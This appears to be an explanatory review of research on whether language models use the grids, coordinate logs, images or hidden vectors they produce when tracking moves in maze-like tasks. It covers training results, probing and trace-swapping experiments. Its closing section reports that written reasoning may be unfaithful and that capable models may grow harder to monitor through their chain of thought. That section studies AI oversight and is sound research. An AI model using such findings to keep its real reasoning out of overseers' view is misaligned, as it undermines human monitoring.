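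Some of the gain may also come from the drawing program rather than the drawing. Turtle moves a pen a given distance at a given angle and tracks its position, so the code can trace a hexagonal path without the model calculating any positions. A useful control would have the program print the final position instead of drawing the path.

A model can also misread the finished picture. Menon and colleagues classified GPT-4o's errors on a different task, recognising handwritten digits drawn in text characters. In most cases, the model had misread a picture that the researchers found easy to read.

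### Generating the image

Multimodal VoT, from *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, works without a drawing program. It uses Anole-7B, as SVoT does. An image tokenizer turns a picture into tokens from a codebook, a fixed list of visual patterns that each have their own vector. The model alternates between writing a move in words and generating the image tokens for the resulting board. The sampling formulas are essentially those of ordinary VoT, with an image in place of each text drawing. Drawing errors can accumulate in use because each new picture follows the model's own earlier pictures, whereas in training it follows a correct one.

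The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct token. It therefore treats a slightly wrong shade of ice and a hole as equally bad mistakes. Multimodal VoT adds a *token discrepancy loss*, which multiplies the probability of each possible token by its distance from the correct one and adds up the results:

```
L_D  =  Σᵢ Σⱼ  P(token j at position i)  ×  distance(j, correct token at i)
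```

The distance is the mean squared difference between the two codebook vectors. Suppose a similar pattern is at distance 0.1 from the correct one, and a very different pattern is at distance 2:

| Correct pattern | Similar pattern | Different pattern | Cross-entropy | Token discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so it pushes the model away from the second prediction more strongly.

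All three tasks test state tracking, because the question supplies the moves. In Maze, the model says which of four labelled places the route reaches. In MiniBehavior, it says whether a list of actions succeeds in carrying a printer to a table and switching it on, or what goes wrong. In FrozenLake, it says whether the player reaches the goal, falls into a hole or ends up somewhere else. Every question includes a picture of the starting board. These are the scores for five ways of training Anole-7B:

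| What the model writes | Maze | MiniBehavior | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71.7% | 72.5% | 77.9% |
| Player's coordinates | 70.2% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| Coordinates of the player and the layout | 97.9% | 98.1% | 61.5% |
| Text, after training on text with images | 86.8% | 84.1% | 64.6% |
| Text and images (multimodal VoT) | 93.0% | 95.1% | 85.6% |

Coordinates did best on two of the tasks if the model first wrote down the layout, but on FrozenLake they did worse than no trace. Wrong coordinates for the holes caused 90.8% of the errors there, so most errors arose when the model converted the picture into coordinates, before it had tracked any moves. Accuracy fell from 94% on 3×3 maps to 39% on 6×6 maps, which have more holes, while Multimodal VoT scored 86% and 89% on the same sizes. Images therefore have an advantage when the question is itself an image, but these results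 are little evidence about maps given as text.

Generating pictures explains only part of the gain on the other tasks. The model in the fourth row saw the intermediate pictures in training but didn't learn to draw them. It still got 15 of multimodal VoT's 21 extra points on Maze and 12 of its 23 on MiniBehavior.

The quality of the pictures mattered, though. Without the token discrepancy loss, the share of correct changes in the Maze pictures fell from 93% to 64%, and the share of correct answers fell from 93% to 75%. On FrozenLake, the share of correct answers fell from 86% to 73%. Better image training could also improve the answers in other ways, so these figures don't prove that the model got its answers from the pictures.

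GPT-4o also did better when given the trained model's picture after each move. Compared with chain of thought, its score rose from 47% to 80% on FrozenLake and from 74% to 86% on Maze. The trained model had already done much of the tracking, so GPT-4o only had to read the result.

### Results from late 2026

Planning is harder for these models than following a given route. *Reciprocal World Models* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same three games to test models that generate images natively, and ran each chosen route in a simulator. Without training on the games, the models succeeded in 2–8% of cases. Multimodal VoT reached 52.6% after training, well below its scores on the multiple-choice questions. The tests also include a version of MiniBehavior seen from the player's viewpoint, which may explain part of the drop.

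The new model, RecWM, had a success rate of 94.9%. It starts each step with blank tokens for its reasoning, action and next picture, and fills them in over 128 rounds. Twice during these rounds, it hides the chosen action and estimates how likely that action is, given the partly finished picture and the rest of the text. If the probability is below 50%, it chooses again. It also rechecks the picture. Without either check, the success rate was 85.2%.

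The picture seems to help with these revisions. When Dong and colleagues hid it while the model checked and rechose actions, average success across the games and a set of robot-navigation tasks fell from 79.1% to 73.1%. But RecWM also writes down coordinates. In the printed Maze example, it states its own cell and the positions of all four destinations before moving. The comparison has no version with this text but without the pictures, so the 94.9% isn't evidence that images work better than a coordinate log.

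Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, tested pictures and coordinates together by supplying correct images. One kind of aid showed the board after each move. Another was a single picture of the starting board with grid lines and coordinates added. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-9B, which reads images but doesn't generate them, on easy puzzles:

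| Aid | Maze | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None, reasoning in text | 25% | 30% |
| New picture after each move | 25% | 20% |
| One picture with coordinates | 90% | 55% |
| New picture with coordinates after each move | 50% | 20% |

Adding coordinates to a single picture helped a lot, but a new picture at every step didn't, even though every picture was correct. The stepwise versions also make the model commit to one move at a time, which may explain why labelled pictures worked less well in those versions than a single labelled picture did. The easy sets are so small that each puzzle is worth five points, and even with the best aid, the model solved only 6% of hard mazes. Most open models that generate images stayed near zero even with correct labelled pictures, so better drawing alone wouldn't have fixed their failures.

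Generated aids can also lower the accuracy of a model that benefits from correct ones. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL 8B scored 44.7% on a maze task with text alone, 49.8% with a correct reference image and 40.0% with a generated one. Text2Space showed the same pattern with character grids. Across ten kinds of visual question and 13 pairings of a model with an image generator, generated pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 points. In 66% of the failures Yu and colleagues examined, the model had requested an unhelpful picture, and in 28% the generator had drawn the requested picture badly.

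Pictures helped consistently on only one of the ten tasks, judging whether an object would fit in a given place. Accuracy on that task rose in 12 of the 13 pairings and never fell. Yu and colleagues suggest that pictures helped here because drawing the object in place shows exactly the hypothetical scene in the question. The state after a move in a maze is also hypothetical, but a maze solver needs a long series of correct pictures.

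### Hidden visual vectors

Mirage, the method in *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025), has the model produce a few vectors between pieces of text instead of drawing pixels. These vectors feed directly into the model's next steps. In the first stage of training, the model learns to produce vectors that match a compressed version of a helper image, which for FrozenLake shows a correct path. In the second stage, the loss covers only the text, so the vectors can change in whatever way improves the answer.

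Neuhaus and colleagues retrained Mirage on FrozenLake to test whether the helper images mattered. It solved 76% of maps of familiar sizes after training with the original images, and 77% after training with randomly shuffled images, which usually paired a map with a picture of a path through some other map. They didn't swap the vectors while the trained model was solving a test map.

The result therefore suggests that the model learned nothing useful from the match between each map and its picture. The final vectors may still have held other information from the second stage, but there is no sign that they helped. Neuhaus and colleagues trained a model on the same map images without any trace, and it solved 78%. On larger maps with distant goals, the two versions of Mirage solved 0% and 3%.

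*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) examines the vectors used in several methods of this kind and reaches a similar conclusion. The vectors carried very little visual meaning and acted more like placeholders that gave the model extra positions to compute with.

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LatentUM*, use hidden vectors differently. Their model writes each move as text and then produces vectors for the resulting board, so it updates a state at every step. This worked almost perfectly on familiar map sizes. The table compares it with models that Neuhaus and colleagues trained:

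| Map in the question | Trace | Familiar sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps, distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 74% | 31% | 1% |
| Image | Verbal | 80% | 29% | 3% |
| Image | Hidden vectors (LatentUM) | 99% | 27% | 4% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates + verbal | 95% | 92% | 83% |

The gap between 4% and 83% doesn't isolate the effect of the traces, because LatentUM read a picture while the coordinate model read coordinates. LatentUM also started from a different base model and trained on 18,000 examples instead of 1,000. The extra training makes its failure on larger maps more surprising, but the input may be the main cause, since all three models that read images did about equally badly on those maps, whatever kind of trace they wrote. Training a model to read coordinates and update hidden vectors could separate the effect of the input from that of the trace.

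Better training targets may still make hidden vectors useful. *Scaffolding Minds* (2026) reports a gain of 23 points on FrozenLake over ordinary fine-tuning, and 9.5 points over the best earlier method of this type, which had the same helper images. The new method's accuracy also fell more slowly as the maps grew. Mirage's result may therefore not apply to other ways of training the vectors.

### Cost and checking

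A coordinate update such as (1,2) takes a few tokens, while RecWM runs the whole model 132 times for every move, including its checks. Training also takes more computation. Multimodal VoT used 32 GPUs, compared with eight for the coordinate version, for the same number of passes through the data. The paper lists the computation needed to generate images as a limitation and recommends finding ways to represent them with fewer tokens.

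An image generator also has to reproduce everything that didn't change. Multimodal VoT sometimes redrew background details in FrozenLake and missed the change it was supposed to make. In Yu and colleagues' examples, generators altered or removed the object the question was about. A model copying a character grid can make a similar error by dropping a wall, but errors in images can be harder to define. It's clear whether a grid cell contains `#`, but a blurred hole may or may not still count as a hole.

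A picture may well be the easiest record for a person to check, since a player standing in a wall is obvious at a glance. Checking pictures automatically is harder, because a program must first recognise what is in each cell, whereas a short program can compare a coordinate log directly with the rules of the game. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* gives accuracy figures for the pictures in Maze and MiniBehavior, but not in FrozenLake, where the images were too detailed to score automatically. Dong and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge whether each picture matched its action, and then had to check that model against human annotators.

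People can't see a board by looking at hidden vectors. A second network could try to translate the vectors into a board, but any error in that board might come from the translation. To find out whether Mirage's helper images made any difference, Neuhaus and colleagues had to retrain the model with the wrong images.

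## Whether the written map determines the answer

A model may not use the character grid or coordinate log it writes, even if people can read it. The model may read its latest map to work out the next move. It may instead track the state in its activations, in which case the map only records what the model has already worked out. Or writing the map may help because each extra token gives the transformer more computation, whatever the map contains.

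Each account predicts something different when an experimenter tampers with the map:

| The model... | One position changed | Map deleted | Map from another puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads its map | Next move starts from the changed position | Accuracy falls | Moves fit the other puzzle |
| reports an internal state | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| only needs extra tokens | No effect | Accuracy falls | No effect |

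A model may do all three, for instance by tracking short routes internally and reading its map on long ones. The reporting account can't fully explain Lee's results, because the 27-billion-parameter model could rarely combine two rearrangements unless it wrote out the steps. A model can't report a state it hasn't worked out, so writing the steps must have helped it work out the result.

### The maze inside a small transformer

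A transformer can also use an internal map without writing one. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*) trained two models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, only on small mazes. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. The input is the maze's adjacency list in random order, with a semicolon after each passage, followed by the start and the goal. The model writes the route as a list of cells. Stan solved 96.6% of the mazes and Terry 94.3%.

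Spies and colleagues first looked at attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the first layer, attention copied the two cells of each passage to the semicolon after them, so the activations at each semicolon represented one passage.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations at a token as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Simple classifiers identified the numbers that indicated whether a particular passage was present. Terry had one such number for each passage, while Stan had two, one specific to the passage and one active for passages in general.

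These numbers might have matched the maze without affecting the route, so Spies and colleagues changed them. To add a passage, they set its number to a high value at every semicolon, and to remove one, they set the number to zero. The rest of the network then ran as usual. If the model used these numbers, its route should fit the altered maze.

Adding passages usually worked better than removing them. In Stan, 35% of the additions succeeded and none of the removals did. The removals had little chance of succeeding, because those mazes listed more passages than Stan had seen in training, and it failed on them even without the intervention.

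Stan and Terry therefore used maps that they never wrote down. But these maps contained the passages, which stay fixed during a route. The model does write the player's changing position at every step, because the route is itself a list of coordinates. The experiment altered only the passages, so it doesn't show whether the model reads its current position from the last cell it wrote.

*Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) trains a model to fill in randomly hidden cells of a route, often without seeing the cells next to them. A variant of the training hid every cell after a random point, so the model had to predict the rest of the route at once. On 10×10 mazes, the model trained this way got at most 73% of individual cells and fewer than 4% of complete routes right. This result concerns training methods and doesn't show what the model represents internally.

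### Maps in the activations of general models

Researchers can also partly reconstruct a map from the activations of general language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B text grids of 7×7 to 15×15 cells and asked for one move at a time. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts what a cell contains from the model's activations and the cell's coordinates.

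Before the model started reasoning, the probe classified up to 76% of cells correctly, compared with 39% for a simpler, linear probe on the same grids. The reconstructed maps were blurred, with several neighbouring cells marked as the player or the goal. But even on the largest grids, the probe's top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position.

After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from describing the surroundings towards choosing an action.

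They also compared each move with the best moves on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the reconstructed one. This could mean the model acted on a faulty internal map. But some of the matches probably happened by chance, because moving the goal a cell or two can easily make a wrong move look right.

Direct interventions gave little support to that explanation. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the player or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens, which is much like giving the model a different grid, or at the token just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the kind of token where the probes had found the map had no effect.

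*Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports clearer maps on a smaller grid of 25 cells. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe correctly classified 96% of cells as free, blocked or not yet revealed, and got the whole map right in 72% of cases. Always guessing the most common label for each position got 61% of cells right and no complete maps. As the title suggests, a model may not use a map that a probe can find. The position units that Martorell silenced may also have gone unused, since silencing them did not lower the success rate.

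Arghal and colleagues also included the current grid in the prompt before every move. The model had to read a map but not update one, so the probe results don't show that it could track a long route internally.

### Learning to solve mazes with the wrong trace

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence, in *Beyond Semantics*, that a trace can help without describing the problem. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells. Each example contained the maze, a log of an A* search and a correct route. In the log, an entry such as `create 3 4 c2 c5` adds cell (3,4) to the list of cells to explore and records that it is two steps from the start and an estimated five from the goal. A matching `close` entry records that the search has finished with that cell.

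The logs for a second set of models were shuffled between mazes. Each log still looked like an A* search but described a different maze, with a different start and goal. The route at the end was still correct for the maze in the question. Because the logs have a strict format, a program could replay every entry and check whether it was legal.

Valmeekam and colleagues used two kinds of training maze. Wilson's algorithm produces mazes without loops, while the other method places walls at random. They also tested the models on cave-like maps, which neither group had seen in training:

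| Training mazes | Trace in training | Wilson mazes | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Shuffled | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Shuffled | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

On Wilson mazes, adding traces to the training data raised accuracy from 10% to about 80%, and it made little difference whether the traces belonged to the right maze or were shuffled between mazes. On mazes with random walls, models trained on shuffled traces did much better than models trained on correct ones. The models trained on shuffled traces never produced a valid trace with a correct answer, so they could not have derived those answers from the traces.

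Even models trained on correct traces sometimes produced an invalid trace followed by a correct route. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of the Wilson model's correct routes had a fully valid trace, compared with 81.1% for the random-wall model. One illegal entry among thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid, so some of these errors may have been harmless.

Reinforcement learning then raised the random-wall model's accuracy on familiar mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model's accuracy also rose, while its traces stayed about as valid as before. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, notes that this kind of training usually rewards only the final solution, regardless of the trace.

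The shuffled models show that a transformer can learn to solve mazes without using the content of its trace, but they don't show that a model trained on correct traces also ignores them. Shuffling makes the trace useless for finding the route, so training teaches the model to work from the maze description instead. Correct traces help find the route, so a model trained on them may well learn to use them.

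In a further experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces in a training set of 50,000 mazes. Shuffling a small share lowered accuracy, but as the share grew past a certain point, accuracy rose again and eventually matched or exceeded the original level. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But the initial drop suggests that the models had partly relied on the traces' content, because a few wrong traces shouldn't have hurt models that always ignored it.

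It's also unclear whether shuffled traces help because the extra tokens give the model room to compute the route as it solves a maze, or because predicting search logs during training teaches it something useful about grids. Training can have this second kind of effect, since practice in drawing improved Qwen3-30B's answers even when it didn't draw.

These models never learned ordinary language, and they saw the same task and format hundreds of thousands of times. A prompted model has mostly learned from text in which a stated position is relevant to what follows, and nobody has trained it to ignore its own map. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, and found broadly similar results. That makes the finding more general, but fine-tuning on shuffled traces also teaches a model to ignore them. Finding out what a prompted model does requires changing its trace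 without retraining it.

### Replacing the reasoning of a prompted model

The closest experiment uses locked files instead of grids. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B had to move log files to an archive without touching locked ones. Messages occasionally reported that a file's lock had been toggled, but not whether the file was now locked. The model had to work out the current state from the old one, as it does when tracking a player across a grid.

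They stopped the models at 400 points each and put different text before the next command. The table shows how many of the attempts to move or delete a file broke the rules because the file was locked:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| Correct table of all files and locks | 32% | 16% |
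| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The dots didn't help, so extra tokens alone can't explain the benefit of reasoning here. This is consistent with the maze results, because those models had been trained with irrelevant traces, while the Qwen models hadn't been trained with the dots.

Even when given a correct table of the current state, the models still often moved files that it listed as locked. They checked less and attempted more moves, so the number of violations per decision didn't fall. The models' own reasoning also included what to do next, which the table did not.

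Mouseli and Moayedi then swapped reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file with its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 with reasoning written for the unlocked version, nearly as often as when the file was unlocked (45). The prompt still included the file's true state, but the model mostly followed the reasoning.

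The swap had a similar effect on Qwen3-8B when the lock had been toggled once, so the model had to update its state. Moves of the locked file rose from 4 to 39 in 122 pairs. For Qwen3.5-9B, they rose only from 7 to 12 in 303 pairs, partly because this model rarely moved the file.

Editing only the statements about locks changed the move in just one pair. The rest of the reasoning still contained the model's conclusions and plan. Tests of spatial scratchpads can have the same problem. If a trace says "the player is at (1,2), so go down", changing the coordinates may have no effect because the next move is already written.

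Deleting old reasoning did little harm as long as the model could reason again. Without any reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts broke the rules. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was about 1.9%, whether or not its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. So the models got most of the benefit from working out the state again, but keeping earlier reasoning became more useful as the history grew.

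Old notes could also mislead a model that didn't reason. In 75 cases, a note correctly said that a file was unlocked, and a later message then toggled the lock. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when it had the note and in 10 when it didn't. An outdated map could similarly mislead a model on a grid task if the model reads it without applying the latest move.

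*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests how a model computes the next step in a more abstract task, by editing activations instead of text. The model updates a state using the rules of one of two small algebraic groups, which are sets of operations that combine in a fixed way. The researchers changed the activations at the token for the current state before the model computed the next one. The next state followed from the edited state in 80% of cases with one group and 91% with the other.

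When the upcoming move was also changed, the next state changed to match. The edit had therefore given the model a state to work from, rather than simply pushing it towards a particular answer. With one group, the model also stayed on the edited course in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states.

### Changing one position on the 4×4 grid

No published study appears to have altered a drawn grid or a logged coordinate partway through a trace and measured whether the model's next move followed the altered version. Two experiments come fairly close. Serval put a false count into a model's reply on a task without a map, and Huang and colleagues swapped in correct grids on a task that involved no moves.

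The missing experiment is easy to describe on the 4×4 map, where the wall is at (2,1) and the moves are Up, Up, Right, Right, Down, Left. Let the model write its log until the fourth move, which takes the player to (1,2). Change that entry, remove everything after it, and let the model continue:

```
entry after 4th move      after Down     after Left
(1,2)   unchanged         (2,2)          (2,2)
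(0,3)   edited            (1,3)          (1,2)
(1,3)   edited            (2,3)          (2,2)
```

If the experimenter changes the entry to (0,3), a model that reads its log should write (1,3) next and finish at (1,2). A model that tracks the true position internally should write (2,2) and stay there. Changing the entry to (1,3) is less useful because both models would finish at the same position. The experimenter should score the next entry as well as the answer, and choose edits that lead the two models to different results.

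A drawing allows a further test, because it also contains the wall. Suppose the model has just drawn the player at (2,2), and the experimenter erases the `#` at (2,1) from that drawing only. The model will move left into (2,1) if it relies on its latest drawing, but will stay at (2,2) if it looks up the walls in the question or in an earlier drawing. Erasing a wall that the player never approaches should make no difference in either case.

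One control would replace the log with the same number of dots to test whether extra tokens alone are enough. Another would change only the spacing of an entry to show how often the model makes a mistake after any disturbance. The experiment would also need routes of different lengths, since a model might track six moves internally but depend on its log after 60.

A reasoning model might also point out that (0,3) can't follow from the previous entry, then return to (1,2). Its final answer would then be correct, as if it had ignored the log, but it must have read the edited entry to reject it. The experiment should count these corrections separately.

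If a model follows a false entry in its log, it can work from the log. In normal use, though, the log and any internal state usually agree, and the model may draw on both. If the model ignores the false entry, it may have recomputed the position from earlier entries, which are also part of the written record.

### Reading a trace to understand the model

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three properties of written reasoning. The reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, has good coverage if it contains every step needed for the answer, and is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. A coordinate log with no errors is legible and covers every move, but the model might still have found the final position some other way.

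Using a program to check a log against the rules helps establish whether the answer is right. The check doesn't show what caused the answer, because a model that tracked the route internally could write exactly the same log.

When a model draws a map before answering and the two agree, the agreement may only mean that both came from the same internal computation. Mistakes are sometimes more informative. If a model's log of its position ends at the wrong cell but its answer is right, it probably didn't take the answer from the last entry. The order of the text can also rule out an influence, since a map that GPT-4 drew after giving its route can't have affected that route.

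The length of a trace does not reliably indicate how much work a problem required. On familiar Wilson mazes, the model that Valmeekam and colleagues trained wrote longer traces when a real A* search would have been longer, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On random-wall mazes, which it had not seen in training, the correlation was 0.02.

Current models can also do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as base models get better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes improve it further. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can also give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI expects these trends to make more capable models harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

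Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, without writing out its reasoning, can correctly answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. For frontier models, that time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The estimate covers many kinds of task, so it doesn't measure how many moves a model can track on a grid. But a person needs only seconds to follow six moves on a 4×4 map, so a current model may well be able to work out where the player ends up before it draws anything. The map is more likely to affect the answer on routes the model can't solve without writing.
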